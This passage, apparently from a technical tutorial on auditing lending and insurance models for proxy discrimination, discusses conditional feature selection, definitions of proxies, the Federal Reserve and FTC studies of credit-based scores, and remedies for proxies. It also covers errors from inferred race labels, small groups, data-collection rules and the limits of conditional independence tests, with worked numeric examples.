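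The cutoff of 0.1 is also somewhat arbitrary. Pavasovic and colleagues chose it because it worked well across their experiments. In their simulated data set of 240 features, the three columns above the cutoff had weights of 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18, so a cutoff of 0.2 would have removed one of them. A feature with a weight just below 0.1 can still have an effect. For example, if β is 5 and half of all applicants have a yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.09, someone who differs from an applicant only on that feature counts for only about 40% as much as someone identical to the applicant.

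Which features are selected depends partly on chance. The starting weights in difFOCI mostly lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so two nearly identical columns can start with very different weights, and the one that starts lower may drop out. The train-test split and the order of the records during training also vary from run to run. In FOCI, the random choice among tied neighbours can determine whether a column's score is above or below zero.

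Reported success rates for FOCI also differ. Azadkia and Chatterjee reported that it found the right three features more than 90% of the time in a simulation with 1,000 candidate features. Pavasovic and colleagues got 70% in their version, even though it had only 100 candidates. The census table gives one list for each conditioning set, without the share of runs in which each column dropped out.

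Finally, a selector may lack the power to detect a real but weak association. In *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient*, Shi, Drton and Han (2021) studied tests that compare the estimate of T with its values on simulated outcomes. The tests keep false positives at the chosen rate and, with enough data, detect any fixed association. But they miss some weak associations that the best available tests can detect in samples of the same size. Shi and colleagues propose comparing each record with an increasing number of neighbours instead of one.

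Conditioning makes the loss of power worse because it divides the records among more groups. The survey's nine race categories and two sexes make 18 groups. In a sample of 1,000, a yes-or-no column that is irrelevant in all of them would have a calculated T of roughly 0.018 on average, compared with 0.002 for two groups. An effect the size of high debt's (0.050) would still stand out, but one the size of low income's (0.008) would be lost. Columns can therefore drop out under joint conditioning simply because the groups are smaller.

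Each explanation has a check that an auditor can run on a dropped column:

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The column adds nothing within groups | Estimate T for the column alone, given the protected attributes. It should be close to zero. |
| Other columns carry the same information | Remove the overlapping columns and run the selector again. The dropped column should return. |
| The cutoff is too high | Look at the weight before the cutoff, and repeat the selection with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.2. |
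| Chance | Repeat the selection with many random seeds and report how often the column drops out. |
| Too little power | Add an artificial column with a known, modest effect within groups and see whether the selector keeps it. |
| Different training settings | Run the selector with and without conditioning under identical settings. |
| Unsuitable coding | Replace numbered categories with yes-or-no columns or broader groups, and run the selector again. |

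## Separating proxies from genuine predictors

Whether a column counts as a proxy depends on the definition used, even after an auditor has ruled out redundancy, chance and poor coding as reasons for its low conditional importance. Current definitions disagree even about common columns such as income.

### Definitions that disagree

Under the strict definition, a proxy predicts the outcome only through group membership. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), such a feature should have little weight in a model fitted to a single racial group. A partial proxy should keep some weight, but a different amount than in a model fitted to all groups. The report calls this change in weight a "differential effect".

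Proxy capacity, a term Sharma takes from Hilde Weerts and colleagues, measures how well a feature reveals the protected attribute, regardless of whether the feature predicts the outcome. Many lenders already screen features this way. Sharma cites interviews by Emily Black and colleagues in which practitioners described looking for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and sorting them into green, yellow and red lists.

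Legal scholars have proposed a third definition, based on why a feature is useful to the firm. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, counts a neutral practice as proxy discrimination if it harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with that group. Under this definition, a firm can discriminate by proxy unintentionally. Other legal accounts require intent, which no importance score can measure.

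The four features in the invented data show where the definitions part ways.

| Feature | Gap in default rates, overall → within groups (points) | Predicts only through group? | Largest share of one group at any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag | 12 → 0 | Yes | 80% |
| High debt | 20 → 20 | No | 50% |
| Low income | 18.4 → 10 | No | 80% |
| Job change | 0 → +20 in A, −20 in B | No | 50% |

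Low income does not meet the strict definition, but it has a differential effect, since its weight falls from 18.4 points to 10. It has the same proxy capacity as the neighbourhood flag. Prince and Schwarcz would probably count it as a proxy too, if it harmed group B, because part of its predictive value comes from group membership.

A characteristic can also correlate with a protected attribute but barely predict the outcome. The Federal Reserve found that a number of characteristics based on department store and retail accounts had correlations above 0.2 with sex but were only minimally related to repayment. Such characteristics can serve to some extent as proxies for sex, but they add almost nothing to a credit score, by proxy or otherwise.

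### Credit scores with race, sex or age held fixed

The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 required the two main official studies of proxies. The Federal Reserve studied credit scores, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the scores that car insurers derive from credit histories.

Credit files contain no record of race or sex, so the Federal Reserve's staff built a new data set. They took a nationally representative sample of 301,536 anonymous credit records from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, as of June 2003, and updated it in December 2004. They added demographic details from Social Security records.

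The staff used these data to build their own credit score, following industry practice as closely as they could. The score used 19 of the 312 characteristics TransUnion supplied and had separate scorecards for people with few accounts, clean records, or serious problems such as a long delinquency. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and gave each person's rank in the population. Black borrowers scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white borrowers.

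To test whether any characteristic was a proxy for race, the staff kept the same characteristics and re-estimated their weights in two ways. One version used only non-Hispanic white borrowers, so differences between races could not affect the weights. The other used all borrowers but gave each racial group its own constant, which absorbed the group's average difference in repayment. The staff left these constants out when they calculated the scores.

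For race, almost nothing changed. The average score of Black borrowers rose by 0.1 points in both versions, and only about 2% of people had their scores change by 5 points or more. The weight on loans from finance companies, which critics had suspected of being a proxy for race, was virtually the same in all three models.

The changes in score are weaker evidence than they seem because the scores are ranks. A lender that used only low income would score low earners at 39.2% and everyone else at 20.8%. Holding group fixed would cut the difference from 18.4 points to 10, but every applicant would keep the same rank. A score based on ranks can stay the same despite a large proxy effect if all the weights shrink together. The staff also compared the weights themselves, which avoids this problem, and found only minor differences.

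For sex, the Federal Reserve reported little evidence of a differential effect and left out the detailed results, which its economists later supplied in a further analysis. Average scores for men and women moved by less than 0.2 points in every sex-neutral version. When the economists also reran the selection of characteristics, the number of credit inquiries entered the scorecard for people with serious problems in every sex-neutral version, although the original procedure had not selected it. Its correlation with sex may have hidden some of its predictive value, as correlation with group does for job change, but the effect on scores was negligible.

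Age was the exception. The staff fitted one model to people aged 40 or older and another to everyone, both with separate constants for each year or band of age. Compared with the model fitted to everyone, the original score was about 0.4 points too high for people under 30 and 1.5 points too low for people aged 62 or older. Recent immigrants, whose American credit histories are short, scored about 0.7 points too high.

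The staff traced much of the change to one characteristic, the average age of a person's accounts. It gained weight when the model held the person's own age fixed, even though the correlation between the two might suggest it would lose weight. In the later analysis, the difference in weight between the most common account age among people 30 and under and the most common among people 62 and older rose from 0.72 to about 0.97.

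This can happen because, in the formula for the invented data, the overall gap is the gap within groups plus a term for group membership, and the two can have opposite signs. Older people have longer credit histories, which predict fewer defaults. If older people also default slightly more often than younger people with otherwise similar files, a model without age will understate the value of a long history, because account age is partly a proxy for age.

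These conclusions may not hold for commercial scores, because the model was the staff's own. A constant for each group captures only a uniform shift, so it would miss a characteristic such as job change that works in opposite directions. The comparison also re-estimated the weights on each of the three scorecards without testing the rule that assigns people to a scorecard, although 17.3 points of the 28.3-point gap between Black and white borrowers came from how the two groups were distributed across the scorecards.

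### Insurance scores with race controls

The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) covers a different outcome, the amount car insurers pay in claims. The agency obtained policies covering July 2000 to June 2001 from five insurers, which together had 27% of the market in 2000. It added race and ethnicity from Social Security records, surnames and census data, and weighted the sample to resemble the country's car owners. African Americans made up a large share of the low scorers. About 26% of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of scores, and 3% were in the highest tenth.

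The economists first found that scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so scores did not work only as a proxy. Scores could still work partly as a proxy wherever the groups differed in average risk. When the economists controlled for risk factors other than scores, insurers paid African American customers 48% more than non-Hispanic white customers under bodily injury coverage, 43% more under collision coverage and 63% more under comprehensive coverage, which includes theft. The difference was only 1% under property damage liability coverage.

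They then added controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model. The table shows insurers' expected payouts for people in the lowest tenth of scores as a multiple of those for people in the highest tenth.

| Coverage | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
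| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The controls weakened the scores in the three types of coverage where African American and Hispanic customers had higher claims, but not in the fourth, as expected if the scores were a partial proxy for race and ethnicity. The drop for comprehensive coverage was the largest but also the least reliable, because the FTC had no good measure of how theft varies from place to place, and the controls may have captured some of that variation.

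To judge the overall size of the effect, the economists calculated how much using scores raised each group's average predicted claims, first with the weights from the model without controls and then with the weights from the model with controls. In the same calculation for the invented data, using low income raises group B's average predicted default rate from 30% to 35.5%, an increase of 18.4%. With the within-group weight of 10 points, the rate rises only to 33%, an increase of 10%.

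| Feature and group | Rise in predicted risk, original weight | Rise, weight with group held fixed | Share due to proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance score, African Americans | 10.0% | 8.9% | 11% |
| Insurance score, Hispanics | 4.2% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Low income, group B | 18.4% | 10.0% | 46% |
| Neighbourhood flag, group B | 12.0% | 0% | 100% |

The controls also reduced the effect of predictors other than insurance scores, including claims history and the number of years with the same insurer. In the FTC's test, its measure of geographic risk raised predicted claims for African Americans by 5.4% without the controls and 4.7% with them.

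The economists also built their own scoring model, then rebuilt it in two ways that held race fixed. Adding the controls left 13 of the 15 credit variables unchanged. Using only non-Hispanic white customers replaced eight of the 15, but the new variables measured similar things, such as delinquencies and heavy debt. Neither version narrowed the differences in scores between groups. Most of the disparity came from variables that also predict claims among people of the same race, and holding race fixed does not remove such variables.

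The FTC has no corresponding findings for sex or age. Insurers in most of the country can use both directly to set premiums, and the agency judged that this direct effect far outweighs any indirect effect through scores.

The FTC (2007) announced that the commissioners had voted 4–1 to issue the study. Harbour (2007) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* that the insurers had volunteered their records when the agency could have compelled a wider group to produce them. The sample probably under-represented high-risk drivers, the original files lacked prior claims and territory, and the race data were imprecise. Harbour warned that the true proxy effect might be larger. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) similarly complained about "handpicked data".

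Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) replied in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that insurers do not record race, so they could not have known which records to alter to get a particular result. The companies had also given written assurances about the data, and studies by the Texas insurance department had reached similar conclusions. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that the analysis counters the idea that scores are principally a proxy for race, but noted that the insurers had chosen to take part.

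The majority's reply deals well with deliberate manipulation but less well with Harbour's point about the size of the effect. The agreement with Texas that Majoras and colleagues cite is about whether scores predict claims and differ between groups, not how much of the scores' value comes from race. One of the FTC's own checks supports Harbour. The estimated proxy effect shrank when the economists replaced their race data with cruder census figures, as expected if errors in recording race hide part of the effect. Such errors make the 11% in the table more likely to be too low than too high. The study handles missing variables better than Harbour allowed, because the economists added claims histories from an industry database and built their own measure of territory.

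### Testing what a feature reveals

Sharma's test measures proxy capacity and needs no outcome. The auditor divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the income distribution or individual occupations, and finds the region with the highest share of a protected group. The feature is a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

max over regions R of P(S = 1 | X in R) ≥ T,

where S = 1 means membership of the group. Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them.

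A single threshold for every group would be uneven. If a group makes up half the population, finding a region where its share is 95% takes evidence that multiplies the odds of membership by 19. This multiplier is called a Bayes factor. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, reaching 95% would take a Bayes factor of about 614. Sharma therefore fixes the Bayes factor, B, and derives a threshold for each group from its population share π:

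T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

| Group's share of the population | Threshold when B is 19 | Bayes factor needed to reach a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 614 |
| 20% | 83% | 76 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.75 |

The user chooses the threshold B. Sharma suggests calibrating it against features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. In the invented data, low income and the neighbourhood flag both have a Bayes factor of 4, because 80% of the people with either feature belong to group B. The test passes both features if the threshold is 19 and flags both if it is 3, and no threshold separates them.

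The test's main advantage is that it finds small sets of values that strongly predict group membership, even when the feature's overall association with membership is weak. Sharma simulated 10,000 records with a group that made up 20% of the population. In one feature, members were concentrated in a single tenth of the values, near the middle. At the second-highest strength of association, the group's estimated share in that tenth was 86%, but the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02. Mutual information also failed to distinguish a strong local association from a weak general one. It was 0.014 both for a feature that rose weakly and smoothly with membership, where the group's highest share was 31%, and for a feature with a rare value whose holders were 92% members.

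The estimates varied somewhat by type of feature. When Sharma set the true share at the 83% threshold, the estimates averaged 81% for the smooth feature, 78% for the pocket and 74% for the rare value. Applying the test strictly would, on average, have missed all three.

On the Adult income data, with B set to 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged private household service, where 94% of workers were women, as a proxy for sex, and several countries of birth as proxies for race. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States as more informative about Asian or Pacific Islander race than birth in the Philippines, China or India, because it averages over the whole population.

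Sharma also applied the test, with B lowered to 3, to the 2018 census income task for California. Among people without a high-school diploma, 29% were "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole sample, and the test flagged education as a proxy. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would have passed.

Sharma's test suits a lender screening columns before any model exists, while conditioning on S suits an auditor with a particular model and outcome. An auditor might still want both. The "Husband" column identifies men almost perfectly, but it could also help predict income among men. If it does, a conditional measure would show that the column is informative, but not that a model could use it to treat men and women differently.

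Looking for pockets is also useful with conditional measures. A column such as occupation can predict default within groups overall, while one rare occupation predicts it only because it correlates with group membership. An auditor who computes one conditional score for the whole column will miss that occupation, so it is worth repeating the calculation for any value that Sharma's test flags.

### What conditioning cannot say about causes

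A feature that still predicts the outcome after conditioning on group may carry the effects of past discrimination. If employers paid members of group B less for the same work, more of them would have low incomes, and low earners in group B would still default more often than other members of group B. Conditioning on group compares people within each group, so it cannot show whether the difference in incomes between the groups came from discrimination, education or the age of the two populations. The 10-point gap within groups would be the same in each case.

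The reverse error, classing a genuine predictor as a proxy, is also possible. For example, earlier lenders might have charged everyone in group B a higher interest rate and nobody in group A, and the extra payments might have caused all the additional defaults in group B. A column recording the higher rate would then match group membership exactly, so shuffling it within groups would change nothing and the auditor would class it as a pure proxy. Yet group membership would affect default through the rate, and lowering the rate would prevent defaults. If the match were nearly exact, each group would have too few exceptions for a reliable estimate.

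Conditioning can also create an association. A lender's data usually cover only the people it approved, which amounts to conditioning on approval. Suppose that in one group, half the applicants live in flagged neighbourhoods and, independently, half have savings. Savers default at 10% and others at 30%, wherever they live. If the lender approved everyone outside the flagged neighbourhoods but only savers inside them, approved borrowers from flagged neighbourhoods would default at 10% and the rest at 20%. The flag would appear to predict default within the group, even though it is unrelated to default among the group's applicants as a whole. The FTC study has a similar gap because the FTC had no information on people the insurers had turned down.

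To distinguish these cases, an auditor needs evidence from outside the table, such as how earlier lenders set their rates, what the approval rules were, or how wages compare for the same work. The conditional measure can only narrow down which columns to investigate.

### Accepted grounds for a decision

Variables that are accepted grounds for a decision, which König and colleagues call resolving variables, can also justify a feature's association with group membership. For example, if income is an accepted ground for lending, a feature that reflects group membership only because it reflects income is also acceptable.

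The neighbourhood flag fails this standard. Assume that, within each group, neighbourhood is unrelated to income and adds nothing about default once income is known. A model that has income and the flag, but not group, would then produce these scores:

| | Flagged neighbourhood | Other neighbourhoods | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 41.2% | 35.0% | 6.2 |
| Other incomes | 25.0% | 18.8% | 6.2 |

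The flag still has a gap of 6.2 points when the auditor holds income fixed, but the gap falls to zero when the auditor also holds group fixed. The flag must therefore contain information about group that income does not, as the second feature did in König and colleagues' simulation of indirect influence.

A column for prepaid phone contracts might give a different result. Suppose these contracts were more common in group B only because low earners prefer them. People with the same income would then be equally likely to have one in either group, so adding group to the conditioning set would not change the column's importance.

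Statistical methods can't determine which variables belong on the accepted list, and practice varies even between industries as similar as lending and car insurance. Lenders routinely treat income as evidence of ability to repay. In car insurance, the FTC observed that income seems to be generally regarded as an illegitimate basis for underwriting or rates, and its economists controlled for neighbourhood income alongside race. Income would therefore be a resolving variable in a lending audit but an illegitimate basis for differences in price in a car insurance audit. Accepting income also means accepting whatever produced the difference in incomes, including any discrimination by employers.

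### Removing, adjusting or averaging

Removing a proxy is the simplest response. It works well for the neighbourhood flag alone, which contributes nothing within groups. Removing a partial proxy, however, can make the model rely more on other proxies. Income is a partial proxy because it is linked with group but also predicts default within groups. If the lender deletes income from the model above because of that link, the flag's gap rises from 6.2 points to 12, because the model now depends on the flag for all its information about group.

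The Federal Reserve considered removing account age but thought this would be counterproductive, because the original model gave account age too little weight. Dropping the characteristics for length of credit history would have lowered the model's KS statistic, which measures how well it separates good borrowers from bad, only from 73.0 to 72.8. But without account age, the scores of 46% of people on the scorecard for clean records moved at least a point towards a worse prediction, while 30% moved towards a better one.

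The FTC tried a variant, choosing variables that predicted claims well and race poorly. The share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%, but the model had no delinquency variables and predicted claims much less well.

Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead. A second model, the adjuster, learns a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the proxy. It is trained to lower the highest group share in any region while keeping the corrections small, and it uses the protected attribute only in training. In the California example, removing education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster cut the highest group share from 29% to 16%, close to the base rate, and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that removal would have lost.

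This method has a flaw that may also explain part of its success. The final model receives the adjusted feature and all the other features used to calculate the correction, so a flexible enough model can learn to subtract the correction and recover the original. For example, an adjuster might add 1 to the low-income column for everyone with high debt. If debt is unrelated to income within each group, the value 1 would then cover low earners without high debt and higher earners with high debt, and exactly half of them would belong to group B. But any model that also has the debt column can subtract it and recover the original low-income column exactly. (The people at each of the values 0 and 2 would still be 80% from one group, so a real adjuster would need more varied corrections.) The adjusted column reveals less about group membership by itself, but all the columns together reveal as much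 as before. Sharma acknowledges that features that each pass the test can still jointly reveal group membership.

A third response, from Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), keeps the feature but corrects its weight. The analyst first fits a model that includes the protected attribute, so the weights on the other features don't pick up its effect. To score someone, the analyst then replaces that person's protected attribute with the population average, so two people who differ only in that attribute receive the same score.

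For low income, the full model predicts default rates of 28% for low earners in group A and 42% for those in group B, compared with 18% and 32% for everyone else. The two groups are equally large, so averaging over them gives 35% for low earners and 25% for others, the same 10-point difference as within each group. The next table compares this averaging with leaving the feature as it is or removing it, in models that use only that feature.

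| Feature and response | Score, with / without | Squared error | Difference between groups' average scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag, left alone | 36% / 24% | 0.2064 | 7.2 |
| Neighbourhood flag, removed | 30% / 30% | 0.2100 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood flag, averaged | 30% / 30% | 0.2100 | 0 |
| Low income, left alone | 39.2% / 20.8% | 0.2015 | 11.0 |
| Low income, removed | 30% / 30% | 0.2100 | 0 |
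| Low income, averaged | 35% / 25% | 0.2033 | 6.0 |

Averaging eliminates the flag without anyone having to decide that it is a proxy. For low income, averaging keeps about four-fifths of the accuracy that removing the feature would lose, and it almost halves the difference between the groups' average scores. High debt keeps its scores of 40% and 20% because its weight does not depend on group. Job change loses all its value because averaging cancels out its effects in the two groups.

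The method worsens calibration, the match between scores and actual default rates. With low income left alone, group A's average score is 24.5%, against a true rate of 20%. Averaging raises it to 27%, while group B's average falls to 33%, against a true rate of 40%. The scores would therefore overstate group A's risk by more than before. Averaging also leaves a 6-point gap between the groups' average scores, which comes from the difference in incomes. A lender that does not accept income as a ground for the decision would need another remedy.

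The Federal Reserve tested a limited version of this approach. It replaced the weights on account age with those from an age-neutral model and left all the other weights unchanged. The advantage to young people and recent immigrants virtually disappeared, but the disadvantage to people aged 62 or older fell by only about half, so other characteristics must have contributed to it. The model lost a little accuracy, all of which had come from the proxy effect.

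Averaging requires data on the protected attribute when the analyst fits the model. According to the Federal Reserve, federal law generally prevents lenders from collecting such data on non-mortgage applications. Sharma notes that it is also unsettled whether lenders may legally use the attribute during development. The Federal Reserve's economists later favoured age-neutral estimation in principle but considered it impractical for this reason, and recommended leaving the small age effect alone.

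## Missing group labels, small groups and other sources of error

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows everyone's race and sex. American lenders rarely have this information outside the mortgage market, so auditors often have to guess it. Wrong guesses can make a pure proxy look like a genuine predictor. Auditors can also mistake a genuine predictor for a proxy when groups are small.

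### Inferred and misrecorded groups

The usual way to infer race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people in the census with the applicant's surname, updates it using the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, and returns a probability for each race. Some auditors use these probabilities as weights, while others assign applicants their most likely race if its probability passes a cutoff, such as 80%.

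A cutoff can miss most of a group. In a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane applied the method to mortgage applicants, who report their own race. With an 80% cutoff, it correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. The association opposed the CFPB's use of the method, but the result is plausible because many surnames are common among both Black and white Americans. A Black applicant therefore usually reaches the cutoff only if they live in a heavily Black neighbourhood.

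Suppose that 20% of the group labels in the invented data are wrong at random. Of the 500 applicants recorded as group A, 400 belong there and 100 belong to group B. The flag applies to 80 applicants from each true group, of whom 16 in A and 32 in B default. The default rate is therefore 30% among flagged applicants (48 of 160) and 21.2% among the rest (72 of 340). Among applicants recorded as group B, the rates are 38.8% for flagged applicants and 30% for the rest. An audit would therefore find an 8.8-point gap within each recorded group for a pure proxy, nearly three-quarters of the original 12 points, because the flag still helps predict an applicant's true group when the recorded label is known.

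| Feature | Gap overall (points) | Gap within true groups | Gap within recorded groups, 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood flag | 12 | 0 | 8.8 |
| High debt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Low income | 18.4 | 10 | 16.2 |
| Job change | 0 | +20 in A, −20 in B | +12 in A, −12 in B |

Even with 5% of labels wrong, the flag would still have a gap of 3.2 points. Significance tests don't solve this problem, because they account for sampling variation but not for labeling errors. With 20% of labels wrong, a within-group permutation test of the flag would give a p-value of about 0.002.

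Errors that depend on address have the opposite effect. Suppose the lender records everyone in a flagged neighbourhood as group B and everyone else as group A. This rule also gets 20% of the labels wrong (100 people in each group), but the flag never varies within a recorded group. Shuffling it within those groups therefore changes nothing, and it scores zero even if it predicts default among people of the same true group. An auditor can't tell from the overall error rate whether a score is too high or too low. An auditor who inferred race from addresses should not use those labels to judge a neighbourhood column.

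*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, explains why assigning people a race by a probability cutoff often exaggerates estimated disparities between groups. One reason is that the people who pass the cutoff live in different places from other members of their group, and outcomes vary from place to place. Weighting people by their race probabilities has a simpler bias, which disappears if the outcome is unrelated to true race among people with the same surname and address.

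If the auditor can learn the true group of a sample of applicants, for example through a survey, the error rates from that sample can undo the damage. With random errors of 20%, the flagged applicants consist of 160 people recorded as A and 340 recorded as B. The true number from group A is

(0.8 × 160 − 0.2 × 340) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 100.

The same calculation for defaulters, (0.8 × 48 − 0.2 × 132) / 0.6, gives 20, which restores the true default rate of 20%. This correction requires that the errors be unrelated to both the flag and default.

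An auditor without a survey can add errors to the group labels and see which features' gaps grow. Flipping another 10% of the labels at random would raise the flag's gap within recorded groups from 8.8 to 10.1 points, while the gap for high debt would stay at 20. If a feature's gap grows as the labels get worse, part of that gap probably comes from group membership.

### Fairness to a guessed group

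A lender that uses guessed group labels to correct its model will adjust some people's scores wrongly. The neighbourhood-only model gives group B an average score 7.2 points higher than group A's. With 20% of labels wrong, the difference between the recorded groups is only 4.3 points. If the lender adds 4.3 points to the score of everyone recorded as A, the recorded groups will have equal averages, but the true groups will still be 4.6 points apart.

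Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study models that must meet demographic parity without knowing a person's group when predicting. They report that the common shortcut of estimating the group and then applying a correction designed for known groups generally fails. In their illustration, it left the uncorrected model's gap between groups in place. The predictor they derive instead uses each person's probability of belonging to a group, and treats a noisy group label as one more input.

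Some experimental results look more reassuring. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) randomly flipped recorded sex with probabilities from 10% to 90%, trained 14 classifiers on four data sets, and scored fairness against the true labels. The fairness of ordinary logistic regressions and random forests changed with the noise on three of the four data sets. Fairness changed little for most of the classifiers with a fairness constraint, and the three designed to tolerate noise did not consistently perform better than the others.

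This steadiness is weaker evidence than it seems. At 50% noise the labels carry no information about group membership, so if a classifier is still fair, the labels can't be the reason. On two of the data sets, the unconstrained models were already roughly fair in some cases. The fairness measure also averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so a disadvantage on one can cancel an advantage on the other. Finally, the labels were flipped at random, whereas errors in inferred race depend on where people live.

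### Rules on collecting race and sex

American law restricts asking people their race more than it restricts guessing it. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for mortgage lenders, who must request race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Regulators have repeatedly postponed a similar requirement for small-business loans.

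Regulation B also lets a lender ask about protected attributes such as race and sex for a self-test, which is a study that the lender designs to check its own compliance and that produces information its loan files don't contain. The results are privileged if the lender takes steps to correct any likely violation. A lender could therefore, in principle, survey a sample of its borrowers and use their answers to measure how often its inferred labels are wrong.

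In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age fall under the ordinary rules for personal data. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most models that assess creditworthiness. These providers may process the restricted data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

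The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this permission to other AI systems and to delay the duties on high-risk ones, so auditors should check the consolidated text before relying on the permission. Ceccon and colleagues point out that providers must show sufficient efforts to detect bias, but that the rules don't define how to do so.

### Small groups

Accurate labels are of little use if a group has too few members. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would detect each of two real effects within a single group with group B's default rates. The figures are calculated with the normal approximation.

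| People in the group | Chance of detecting high debt (20-point gap) | Chance of detecting low income (10-point gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | over 99% | 47% |
| 200 | 84% | 22% |
| 100 | 55% | 14% |
| 50 | 31% | 9% |

The effect of low income is harder to detect because its gap is smaller and because only a fifth of group B lacks the feature. With 50 people, the test would detect this effect barely more often than it would give a false positive.

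If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly over the census data's 18 combinations of race and sex, each group would have about 56 people. Real group sizes are much less even. If 5% of applicants were Black, about 25 of the 1,000 would be Black women, and the chance of detecting the 20-point gap for high debt among them would be less than one in five.

Pooling the cells helps if an effect has the same direction in all of them. The auditor can count the defaulters with the feature across all 18 cells and compare that total with the totals after within-cell shuffles. For high debt, this test has almost as much power with 18 cells as with two groups. But it would miss the effect of job change, whose direction varies, and a statistic that counts deviations in either direction would accumulate noise from all 18 cells.

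A statistically insignificant result is therefore not evidence that a feature is a proxy. Even with all 500 members of group B, a test would miss the real effect of low income more than half the time. To call a feature a pure proxy, the auditor needs a confidence interval showing that the gap within groups is small. For the neighbourhood flag, the observed gap is zero in both groups of 500, but the 95% interval for a common gap runs from −6.8 to +6.8 points. This rules out an effect as large as low income's but not one of 5 points.

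An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The auditor decides in advance that gaps below, say, 5 points do not matter, then tests whether the data can rule out a larger gap. For the neighbourhood flag, the test would need about 4,100 applicants to have an 80% chance of ruling one out.

Merging small groups increases the sample size but can again confuse the feature's effect with differences between the groups. Merging groups A and B, for example, brings back the flag's 12-point gap. The same can happen in a category such as "non-White" if some groups within it have both higher default rates and more flagged addresses than others. Merging also cancels effects that run in opposite directions. If the feature has a similar effect in each group, merging is safe when the feature is equally common in the groups or when they default equally often at the same value of the feature. The auditor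 can check both conditions in a larger data set. Much of the available software encourages merging. Four of the classifiers that Ghosh and colleagues tested support fairness constraints for only two groups, and Generali Lince and colleagues also restrict their method to two.

Having few members of a group in the training data is a separate problem. Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from their training data and found this less harmful than combinations of proxies and biased labels. They could measure the harm only because they kept that group in the test data.

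### What a test of conditional independence can promise

Auditors who treat income as an accepted ground for lending want to hold it fixed too, and income is continuous. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the feature and outcome are conditionally independent, it will also detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time. Such a test does no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time, however strong the dependence is and however many records the auditor has.

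*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves a version of this result with a resampling argument. For example, suppose that debt predicts default at every level of income, and that a database holds a billion applicants from this population, with incomes recorded so precisely that no two are equal. Each income in the database identifies one person, so it determines both that person's debt and whether they default. Within the database, debt and default are therefore conditionally independent given income.

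A random sample of 1,000 applicants, drawn from the database with replacement, includes the same person more than once about one time in 2,000. Otherwise, the sample is just like one from the original population. A test that detects the dependence in the population will therefore falsely indicate dependence in the database.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter example, in which two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The first two appear strongly related and the third appears irrelevant, although it accounts for their whole relationship.

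Conditional independence can be tested given race or sex because many people share each value. Group A, for example, has 500 people with different debts and outcomes. The auditor can test for ordinary independence within each group and combine the results. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that with discrete conditioning variables, a test can keep its false positive rate within the chosen limit at every sample size and still detect any dependence given enough data. But crossing race and sex with exact age and postcode soon produces groups of one person, which provide no evidence about conditional independence.

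Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee, that the false alarm rate approaches 5% for each particular distribution as the sample grows. The t-test for a mean has only this guarantee when it assumes just a finite variance, yet it eventually detects any nonzero mean. By contrast, Sutherland proves that when the variables are continuous, every conditional independence test with this guarantee detects some dependent distributions barely more than 5% of the time, even with unlimited data. This limit is still less severe than the one under the stronger guarantee. Sutherland also constructs a test that, in the limit, detects every dependence more than 5% of the time and is certain to detect any dependence above a chosen strength.

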